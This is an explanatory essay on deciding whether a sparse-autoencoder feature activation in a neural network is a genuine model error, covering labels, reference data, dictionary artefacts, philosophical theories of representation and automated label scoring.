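# Deciding when a feature activation inside a neural network is a model error

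## What a feature activation is and what can be wrong with it

Interpretability research tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand. Researchers often break a network's internal activity into features and treat each one as standing for one property of the input, such as "known person" in a chatbot or "alpha helix" in a protein model. For example, a feature labeled "legal text" might activate when a language model processes a recipe for onion soup. The recipe has nothing to do with law, so the natural conclusion is that the model has made a mistake.

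That may be premature. The researcher has seen only a number. A separate program extracted it from the model's activity, another language model probably wrote the label "legal text", and the researcher or a dataset supplied the judgment that the recipe contains no law. A fault in any of these would look the same to the researcher. Until someone finds the cause, the soup case is an apparent error, meaning a feature activation that disagrees with the reference standard. The reference standard is the independent source that settles whether the property is present.

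### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main list, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Each component takes its input from this list and adds its output back, so the list at any layer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

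A neuron, a single unit in the network, usually stands for more than one property. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, the still unproven hypothesis that networks store more properties than they have neurons. But a toy calculation in the same paper shows that mixing properties can lower the loss even when there are enough neurons to keep them separate. Suppose one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and gives three words equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the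 model always splits its prediction equally between two words, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons at once. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary: a second, much simpler network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. It has two halves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder takes the activity **x** and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

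$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of weights, *b*ᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from the strengths, giving each feature its own direction **d**ᵢ:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the rebuilding error plus a charge for using features at all:

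$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero on most inputs. A feature's activation is its strength *f*ᵢ multiplied by the length of its direction **d**ᵢ, or just *f*ᵢ when that length is one.

In a small example, the network's activity consists of two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "legal text" with direction (1, 0), "cooking" with direction (0, 1) and "program code" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, every encoder offset is −0.5, and the decoder offset is zero.

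| Input | Activity | "Legal text" | "Cooking" | "Program code" | Rebuilt activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | (5.0, 0.2) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | (4.5, 0) |
| Onion soup recipe | (0.9, 3.0) | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | (0.4, 2.5) |
| Python script | (−3.0, −4.0) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | (−2.7, −3.6) |

The recipe activates "legal text" at 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the training loss on the recipe is 0.79. Forcing "legal text" to zero would raise the loss to 1.31, because the rebuilt activity would then miss the first number entirely. Training therefore favors switching "legal text" on here, even though the objective has no term for law or any other meaning.

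Whether a feature activates also depends on the choice of dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs, developed partly in response to shrinkage, in which the penalty in the loss tends to lower all activations. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and a Top-*k* autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest features. If the miniature dictionary used a threshold of 1 or kept only the strongest feature, the soup would no longer activate "legal text", even though the network under study would be unchanged.

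Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of that work, lists "legal language" and "nutrition statements" among its features. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of up to about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the activity rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

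Researchers disagree about whether such a unit should be called a "feature". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) finds no satisfying formal definition and notes that many researchers call the dictionary's units "latents" to avoid confusion. A looser definition works better for diagnosing errors, because the stricter one assumes the link between activation and concept that an apparent error puts in doubt. In this looser sense, a feature is a direction or unit that someone treats as representing one property.

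A label is a short description of what a feature responds to or does. A language model now usually drafts it from the texts that activate the feature most. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, on examples with known answers, to read a chosen property from the network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an ablation, researchers subtract a feature's contribution partway through the computation, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. Steering adds or strengthens a direction. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

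### What could explain the soup

The label may be wrong. Leases and recipes both number their parts and give orders ("The tenant shall…", "Add the stock"), so anyone who had looked only at contracts would take a feature for numbered instructions to be a legal feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a typo in ordinary English, so they settled on the label "errors in code". Anyone who had labelled it "typo" would have counted the division by zero as a false activation.

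The reference data may also be wrong. The page might be labeled "recipe" because it came from a cooking website, even though the passage that activated the feature is the copyright notice under the ingredients. In that case the feature is right. Sharkey and colleagues cite a real example in which a single dictionary unit was more accurate than the official answers in a standard language benchmark.

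A dictionary artefact is an apparent model error that actually comes from the sparse autoencoder. The miniature dictionary shows how one could arise. The recipe's activity had 0.9 in its first position, perhaps for a reason unrelated to law, and the legal feature was the most efficient way to rebuild it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dictionary can score well on reconstruction or interpretability and still misrepresent the model's features.

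If all of that is correct, the remaining possibility is misrepresentation, in which the network's own activity represents legal text as present when there is none. A real misrepresentation can still be harmless, at least on a given input. After "finely chop the", the model still predicts "onions" because the cooking content outweighs the legal content. Bricken and colleagues suggest more generally that a feature might be active only where other features already make the words it promotes very unlikely.

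A misrepresentation is more serious when it changes the output, for example when the soup recipe continues with "the party of the first part". Templeton and colleagues produced a similar error deliberately. They gave the model a short function that multiplies 1 by 2 and held a feature for addition at five times its normal maximum. The model output 3, along with an explanation that the function returns a sum. A false internal state can therefore lead to a wrong answer and a wrong explanation of that answer. The experiment does not show how often this happens at the strengths features reach without intervention.

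A weak activation, such as the soup's 0.4 on "legal text" when the lease scored 4.5, may not be an error. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script and found that only 25% of the tokens were Arabic when it was barely active, against 98% when its activation was above 5. Arabic makes up just 0.13% of the training text, so even the weakest activations pick it out at nearly 200 times the background rate. They are wrong three times out of four only if each is read as a flat statement that Arabic is present. Templeton and colleagues also found that their features became less specific as activations weakened, and offered several possible reasons. The strength might express the model's confidence, or a feature might respond faintly to related ideas, and neither of those is a mistake. They also listed an imperfect dictionary, interference between features and a slightly inaccurate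 label. The decline alone does not show which of these reasons apply.

A model can give a wrong output even when the feature activation is correct. Suppose the model reads the lease and "legal text" fires at 4.5, as it should, but the model answers "a recipe" when asked what kind of document this is. This is a readout error, and a search for features that disagree with their labels would not find it. Correct information inside a network may not govern the output. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases where a probe reads a property with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

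### False, spurious and missed

A feature can be accurate even when a system uses it wrongly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier that came to depend on gender features to tell professors from nurses, because its training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Those features may still detect gender accurately, in which case a feature for women is correct to fire on a woman's biography. The features are spurious because the choice of profession should not depend on them.

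The legal feature could end up in the same position. Suppose a company builds a fraud filter from the model's activity, and most of the fraudulent letters in its training data imitate law firms. The filter then blocks genuine letters from solicitors. The "legal text" feature fires correctly on these letters, so the company needs to remove the filter's dependence on the feature rather than repair the feature itself. One can find a misrepresentation by comparing the activation with the input, but finding a spurious feature requires a view about what the task should depend on, which can't be learned from inspecting the input. Both faults can occur together, as they would if the filter also blocked the onion soup.

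A feature can also stay off when its property is present, and these missed activations are harder to study. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the text fitted the label wherever a feature fired (its specificity), but had more difficulty measuring how reliably it fires on text that fits (its sensitivity), partly because it is hard to generate suitable text without bias. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using the label. They showed a language model examples of text that activates a feature, had it write ten similar passages, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated passages do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters judged 79% of the passages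 that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Even so, a missed activation is weak evidence against the model. The Arabic feature stayed off on five instances of the prefix "al-", but another feature specific to Arabic script fired on those same five. The model had the content, and a different feature in the dictionary represented it. In the same way, "legal text" might stay off for a lease because a narrower "tenancy agreement" feature fires instead. A researcher can trace a false activation back to what produced it, but after a missed one has to search the other features, or train a probe, before concluding that the content is absent.

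### The order of the checks

Each check removes one rival explanation, and the order matters because the later checks take the earlier ones for granted. If a researcher ablates "legal text" and the soup recipe improves, the direction clearly had an effect. But if the feature really detects numbered instructions, the finding says nothing about law. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that evidence of association does not license claims about the effects of an intervention, and that an intervention does not by itself fix what a feature means. A researcher with the onion soup in hand would therefore proceed as follows:

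1. Decide what the feature ought to represent and how strong an activation has to be before it counts. This removes cases where a faint or related response was never an error.
2. Label the feature and score the label, to rule out a wrong description.
3. Check the reference data, to rule out a recipe with a copyright notice in it.
4. Test the dictionary, to rule out an artefact.
5. Have people audit the feature, to catch mistakes that the automatic labelling and scoring share, and to judge whether the task should depend on the feature at all.
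6. Intervene on the feature, to separate a harmless misrepresentation from one that changes the output.
7. Find the stage at which the error arose, to separate a wrong internal state from a wrong use of a right one.

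## Deciding what the feature ought to represent

Suppose a feature in an image model fires on every photograph of a face or an electrical socket, whose holes resemble eyes and a mouth. One researcher labels the feature "face" and counts the sockets as errors, while another labels it "face or socket" and finds no errors. Both researchers have the same activations, so they cannot tell from the activations which label is right.

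In 1987, Jerry Fodor posed the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement) as an objection to the idea that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents something like "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Even when the animal is a dog, the light it reflects forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the brain state. The light and the image occur with the state about as reliably as the dog does, so correlation gives no reason to say the state represents the dog rather than either of them.

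*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Fodor's own answer, which is that some causes depend on others. A cleverly painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Zebras would still trigger it if nobody had ever painted a mule, so the concept represents zebras. By the same reasoning, the image feature represents faces if its response to sockets depends on its response to faces and not the other way round. But the network might compute both responses from two dark spots above a line, in which case neither depends on the other.

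A better measure of correlation does not help. The usual one is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses to define what it is for an internal state *R* to carry information about a property *Z*:

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and *H*(*Z*|*R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 450 show faces, 50 show sockets and 500 show landscapes, and the feature fires on exactly the faces and sockets. Half the images show a face or socket, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given image does, and the feature removes all of it. The uncertainty about whether an image shows a face is 0.99 bits, and 0.23 bits remain after looking at the feature, so the feature carries only 0.76 bits about faces. Choosing the label by correlation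 therefore gives "face or socket", and under that label the feature never errs.

### Information, usability and use

The socket example comes from *Use and usability* by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who set it in the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that responds to faces. They assume for the sake of argument that face-like objects produce the same response there as real faces, though the imaging study that supplied their pictures found differences. They then distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation.

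At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. The face area then represents "face or face-like object", so its response to a face-like object is correct. Baker and colleagues also describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, but the visual system carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the glasses. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the mistaken reach cannot be the result of a misrepresentation.

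The second level requires the information to be useful for some goal, or to be in a form the rest of the system could read. If the goal is to identify other people, a response to a socket doesn't serve it, so the response counts as a misrepresentation. The format can also create errors. Faces and sockets might produce different patterns of activity that only a complicated boundary could separate. If later stages can draw only a straight boundary, they will classify some sockets as faces.

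At the third level, the state must affect what the system does. Electrical stimulation of the face area produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. A misrepresentation at this level is a state that occurs when no face is present but has the effect a real face would have. Baker and colleagues also describe misuse of correct information, which amounts to a readout error.

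The usual evidence about features covers all three levels. A list of the texts that activate a feature most is evidence about what information the feature carries. A successful linear probe shows that the information is in a usable form, and ablation or steering can show that the model uses it. A label drafted from the top-activating texts, however well it fits them, is therefore not enough by itself to show that an activation is an error.

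### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, begins with an imagined mistake. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test that suggestion, one needs an account of what it is for a model to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

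- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The third is there because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. If the model succeeds because it uses information about parts of speech, it should also be able to fail because that information is wrong.

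Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the criteria as experiments. To test for information, researchers train a probe to read the property. To test for use, they remove the information and check whether performance drops. To test for misrepresentation, they copy activity from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, and check whether the model then treats the second input as having the property. This last experiment shows that an intervention can make the model misrepresent the property, but not that the model misrepresented "waltzes" without intervention. To show that, a researcher would have to find the "verb" state on the original sentence, change it to "noun", and check whether the model then accepts the sentence.

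Yetman rejects the third criterion, which builds the possibility of error into the definition of representation. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. A map's accuracy therefore doesn't explain by itself whether its user succeeds or fails. On Yetman's account, a state represents a property if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, as Harding does, because a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

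Even if Yetman is right about the definition, an auditor looking for false states has to allow for the possibility of error. The highway map is a harmless misrepresentation, because it is false about the side streets whether or not anyone drives there. The reversed compass is a readout error.

### What training selected the feature to do

Harding's criteria test whether the activity represents a given property, such as "verb". They provide no reason to choose "verb" over "word ending in -es that follows a verb". Teleosemantics is an attempt to provide one by appealing to function. Landau and Keren trace the classical version to Ruth Millikan's work in 1984. On that view, a state represents what its function is to indicate, and its function depends on why evolution preserved it.

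Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Karen Neander's example of the toad. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and toads with this state caught more flies. Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving things. On her view, a toad that snaps at a drifting scrap of black card has perceived it correctly. But if the state's function is to find food, the toad has misperceived the card. Appealing to selection rules out many candidate contents, but it leaves both of these, so it doesn't settle whether the toad made an error.

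Goldstein and Levinstein apply the theory to language models. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss, so a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever reduced the loss. Mutations are random, unlike training updates, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this makes no difference because evolution and training both provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The model may also represent more than text. Keeping track of physics helps to predict the next word in a physics textbook, so training on prediction could select for states that track the world.

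Whether the feature malfunctions when it activates on a socket depends on the training data. If the data contained sockets and the model incurred a loss whenever it treated one as a face, then training favoured telling the two apart, and the activation is a malfunction. Without sockets in the data, "face" and "face or socket" reduced the loss equally, and the disjunction problem returns. An auditor who cannot inspect the data may not know which case applies. Harding notes that the question of function is complicated by models going through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should also count.

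Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is the best-known objection to theories of this kind. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on the classical view its states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this for the first moments but holds that the copy acquires representations as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. This reply helps less with a network whose weights no longer change. If a file of random numbers happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, every experiment would give the same result on both networks, yet on the classical view only the trained one could be wrong about anything. So if whether an activation is an error depends on training history, experiments on the network alone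 cannot confirm that it is one.

### A wrong state or a different algorithm

Detailed causal knowledge of a network does not remove the problem either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if the shapes are the same and the faces have the same expression, or if both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm, M, checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the expressions match, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

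On this account, a network implements M if there is a suitable translation between its internal states and M's variables, such that intervening on either has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other. For instance, if a researcher forces the state for "same expression" to "different", the network's answer should change just as M's would.

Suppose the network follows M, except that it treats a smile followed by a frown as a matching pair. A second algorithm, M\*, includes this exception, so its second step checks whether the faces show "the same expression, or a smile followed by a frown". The table gives the answers when the two shapes match.

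| Faces | M | Network | M\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, smile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frown, frown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frown, smile | No | No | No |
| Smile, frown | No | Yes | Yes |

If M describes the network, the network's state in the last row means "same expression", which is false, so the state is a misrepresentation. The network then gets the final answer wrong by applying a sound procedure to that false intermediate result. If M\* describes the network, the same state means "same expression, or a smile followed by a frown", which is true, so it is not a misrepresentation. The final answer is still wrong for the task, because the network correctly carried out a faulty procedure. M\* fits the network better, and strictly speaking the network implements M\* and not M.

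To call the state wrong, then, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest two. First, the larger system around the network may tend to correct the answer as an error, so that M describes the ideal that correction moves the network toward. Second, M is simpler, and habitually attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. They connect this with generalisation, since someone who has learned M should also cope with a version of the task that uses up and down arrows instead of faces.

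The first reason suits a model that is still in training. Once the weights are frozen, nothing corrects the model toward M unless the developers count as part of the larger system. Prediction is a more practical test because the auditor can show the network new expressions. If the network goes wrong only on a smile followed by a frown, M predicts everything else, and M\* just adds a memorised exception. But if the network also treats a smile followed by a wink or a yawn as matching, then "same expression, or a smile comes first" is a short rule that predicts new cases better than M does. The auditor should then conclude that the network learned a different rule, instead of counting each case as a misfire.

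### Why the mapping needs limits

How much the comparison between M and M\* can show depends on how complicated a translation the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit, every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
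2. Every layer retains enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough translation can itself run the algorithm. Each layer still contains the whole input in some form, so the translation can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a pattern of activity that leads to the required output.

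The fifth assumption can hold for networks that make mistakes, because the "task" can be any function, including the one that gives the network's actual answers, right or wrong. M\* computes that function, and so does an algorithm that compares the expressions correctly but makes an error in the last step whenever a smile precedes a frown. With unlimited translations, the network implements both algorithms, so there is no fact about whether the error lies in the intermediate state or in how the network uses it.

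The problem also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. They learned a translation for this variable, transferred its value from one sentence to another inside the network, and measured how often the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible non-linear translation, the score was perfect even for untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

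The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. On a different task, the flexible translation stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms the researchers tried. Even so, a successful intervention means little without a limit on the translation. Work with linear probes and sparse autoencoders already limits it by looking for properties along directions in the network's activity. This assumes that networks store information along directions, which can be false. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but know of no pretrained large language model that does so for a variable that affects its output.

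### Four standards for one activation

The arguments so far suggest four standards against which an auditor could judge a feature: the truth about the world, the task specification, the training objective, and how the rest of the model uses the feature. The verdict on a single activation can depend on which standard the auditor applies. Suppose a humorous cookbook prints its onion soup recipe as a contract ("The Cook shall, prior to the Effective Time, chop the Onions"), and the "legal text" feature fires strongly. A publisher is using the model to find documents in contract language for a proofreader who checks defined terms. When this feature fires, later layers normally add a warning that the answer is not legal advice.

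| Standard | What the feature ought to track | Verdict on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth about the world | Whether the document has legal force | Error |
| Task specification | Whether the document uses contract language | Correct |
| Training objective | Whatever helps to predict the next word | Correct, since more contract language follows |
| Downstream use | Whether someone needs a legal warning | Error |

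Truth is the most natural standard and the easiest to explain to people outside the field, but a feature can depart from it for good reason. Baker and colleagues point out that an animal may be better off with a "predator nearby" state that often gives false alarms, because running from nothing does much less harm than failing to run from a predator. An auditor who counted only false alarms would recommend a change that makes the animal more likely to be killed.

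The task specification reflects such consequences. It also fits Harding's framework, in which a task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. But specifications are usually incomplete. The publisher may never have thought about parodies, and Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers often have only a vague, partial description of the task they are studying.

The training objective is explicit, but it can reward behavior that nobody wants in the finished system. A base model, trained only to predict text, may score well on its training objective by guessing a sport for an athlete it has no information about. By the same standard, a feature that helps the model reproduce a popular misconception is working correctly.

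Downstream use is the standard closest to the model's own workings, and establishing it requires interventions. But if a feature is taken to represent whatever later layers do with it on the input in question, it can never be wrong. The auditor therefore has to find out how later layers respond to the feature on ordinary inputs before asking whether that response suits the unusual input.

For a system in use, the task specification is usually the best main standard, because people rely on the system to do that task. The other standards are still worth applying, since a disagreement between standards can help developers find the remedy. If an activation is wrong for the task but right by the training objective, the model learned what training rewarded, and the developers should look at the data or the objective. If it is wrong by both, the model failed to learn something that training rewarded.

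### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Human judgement is a poor guide when a pattern is real but invisible to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely on many such patterns. They made adversarial examples by altering pictures of, say, dogs so that a classifier took them for cats, though a person would notice no change. They then labelled the altered pictures "cat" and trained a new classifier on them. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new classifier recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that really are associated with cats.

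A feature that detects such a pattern would seem to misfire on the altered dog. Its activation is correct by the training objective, because the pattern does predict the label "cat", but it is wrong, or at least spurious, if the task is defined as naming the animal a person would see. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to interference between features, which would make the activation an ordinary fault.

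The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in 2020 that predictive success does not establish what these patterns are. They might be real properties of the things in the photographs, or artefacts of the way the networks process images. Artefacts can still be useful. A lens flare is not part of the scene, but a photographer who knows how flares arise can use it to work out where the sun was. An auditor should therefore not call a pattern spurious merely because people cannot recognise it, but should ask where it comes from and whether it will still predict the right answer in the conditions where the system has to work.

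### What to write down before looking

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the interpreter needs. An auditor cannot avoid these choices but can make them in advance. Anyone who has already seen the activations can reword the property until the odd case fits, or narrow it until the case becomes an error. For the publisher's "legal text" feature, a record made beforehand might read as follows:

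- **Property:** the text uses the language of contracts or statutes. Parodies count. Numbered instructions in everyday language do not.
- **Standard:** the publisher's task specification, with the training objective as a secondary comparison.
- **Inputs:** English-language documents submitted to the publisher.
- **Location:** one dictionary feature at one named layer, with no further translation.
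- **Threshold:** an activation below 1 does not count as detecting the property.
- **Costs:** missing a contract is ten times as bad as sending the proofreader a recipe.
- **Rival description:** "numbered instructions of any kind". If the feature fires on more than half of a fresh sample of numbered, non-legal instructions, the auditor will change the label instead of counting errors.

The last entry prevents the auditor from defending a favourite label however many exceptions turn up. The figure of one half is a judgement, and another auditor might choose a stricter one. Setting either figure in advance is better than choosing one after seeing the sample.

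## Labelling a feature and scoring the label automatically

A dictionary can contain millions of features, far too many for people to label, so researchers usually have language models write and check the labels. A bad label can create apparent errors. If it is too narrow, correct activations look false, as happens with the onion soup recipe if the feature labelled "legal text" really detects numbered instructions. The feature can also seem to stay off when it should fire, because its label is too broad.

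### From activating texts to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short explanation of what activated it. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. An explanation scored higher when the predictions matched the real activations more closely. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and that only a little over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

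Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for sparse autoencoders. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long and with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description of the pattern.
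3. Give a language model the description and test whether it can predict the feature's behaviour on other excerpts.

Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features. The choice of text matters from the first step. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never fired on a web sample, compared with only 1% on a dataset closer to the training data.

The test in the last step can take several forms:

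- **Simulation** is the original method. The scoring model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection** asks which whole excerpts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in each excerpt and asks whether the marks fit the label.
- **Generation** asks for new texts that fit the label and counts how many activate the feature.

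Scoring 100,000 features with the same open model costs about $18,700 by token-by-token simulation, but only $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. The cheaper scores are not obviously worse. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels, fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). They recommend using more than one score, because a label with the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Generation is a harder test, and when EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, tried it on 300 labels, a significant fraction produced no sentences that activated the feature.

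In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) set out to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people could inspect. For each feature, they sorted documents into bins by how strongly they activated it, with a separate bin for documents that did not activate it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a label of at most 20 words from ten documents, then used the label to guess which bin each of 50 documents came from. The researchers kept only features whose guessed and true bins had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.

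### Four measures of fit

A single score does not show what is wrong with a label, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures four things. It uses a language model to write test texts and to rate how clearly a text expresses the label.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Write texts from the label and compare their activations with those of random natural texts | The label is too imprecise, or simply wrong, to produce activating text |
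| Responsiveness | Rate natural texts and compare the activations of those that fit the label with those that do not | The feature responds about equally to both |
| Purity | Rank the same natural texts by activation and check whether those that fit come first | Other content also activates the feature strongly |
| Faithfulness | Change the feature's strength and count how many continuations express the label | The feature does not push the output towards the labelled concept |

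Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If *a* is the activation on a random text that fits the label and *a′* the activation on one that does not, the score is

$$|2\,P(a > a') - 1|$$

Purity is the average precision, which is found by going down the ranking, calculating at each fitting text the share of texts so far that fit, and averaging these shares. Suppose a feature labelled "legal text" fires at 6 on a lease, 5 on the soup recipe, 4 on a contract, 3 on a statute and 0 on a novel. The legal texts have the higher activation in four of the six comparisons with the other texts and the lower in two, so responsiveness is 0.33. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so purity is 0.81. If the soup recipe's activation fell to 1, both scores would be perfect, even though the feature still fired on a recipe. Both measures depend only on the order of the activations, so an auditor cannot use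 them to count errors.

Faithfulness compares the best steering result with the result when the feature is at zero. If 10% of continuations are about law with the feature at zero and 40% are at the most effective steering strength, steering has gained 30 of a possible 90 percentage points, so faithfulness is 0.33.

The combination of scores often shows what is wrong with a label. One feature responded to having something "under one's belt" but was labelled "belt". Sentences written from that label did not activate the feature well, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity stayed high because the label was close to the real pattern. Another label captured its feature's main meaning but left out others, so its purity was low.

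On Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting features, the labels for a dictionary of about 16,000 Gemma features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. Labels for a dictionary four times as large scored lower on all three, with clarity at 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe exactly.

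### Scores that do not punish a wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked whether common metrics give a wrong label a lower score than the right one. Their simplest example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They treat the label as a prediction of which pictures activate the neuron, so recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

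| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog".

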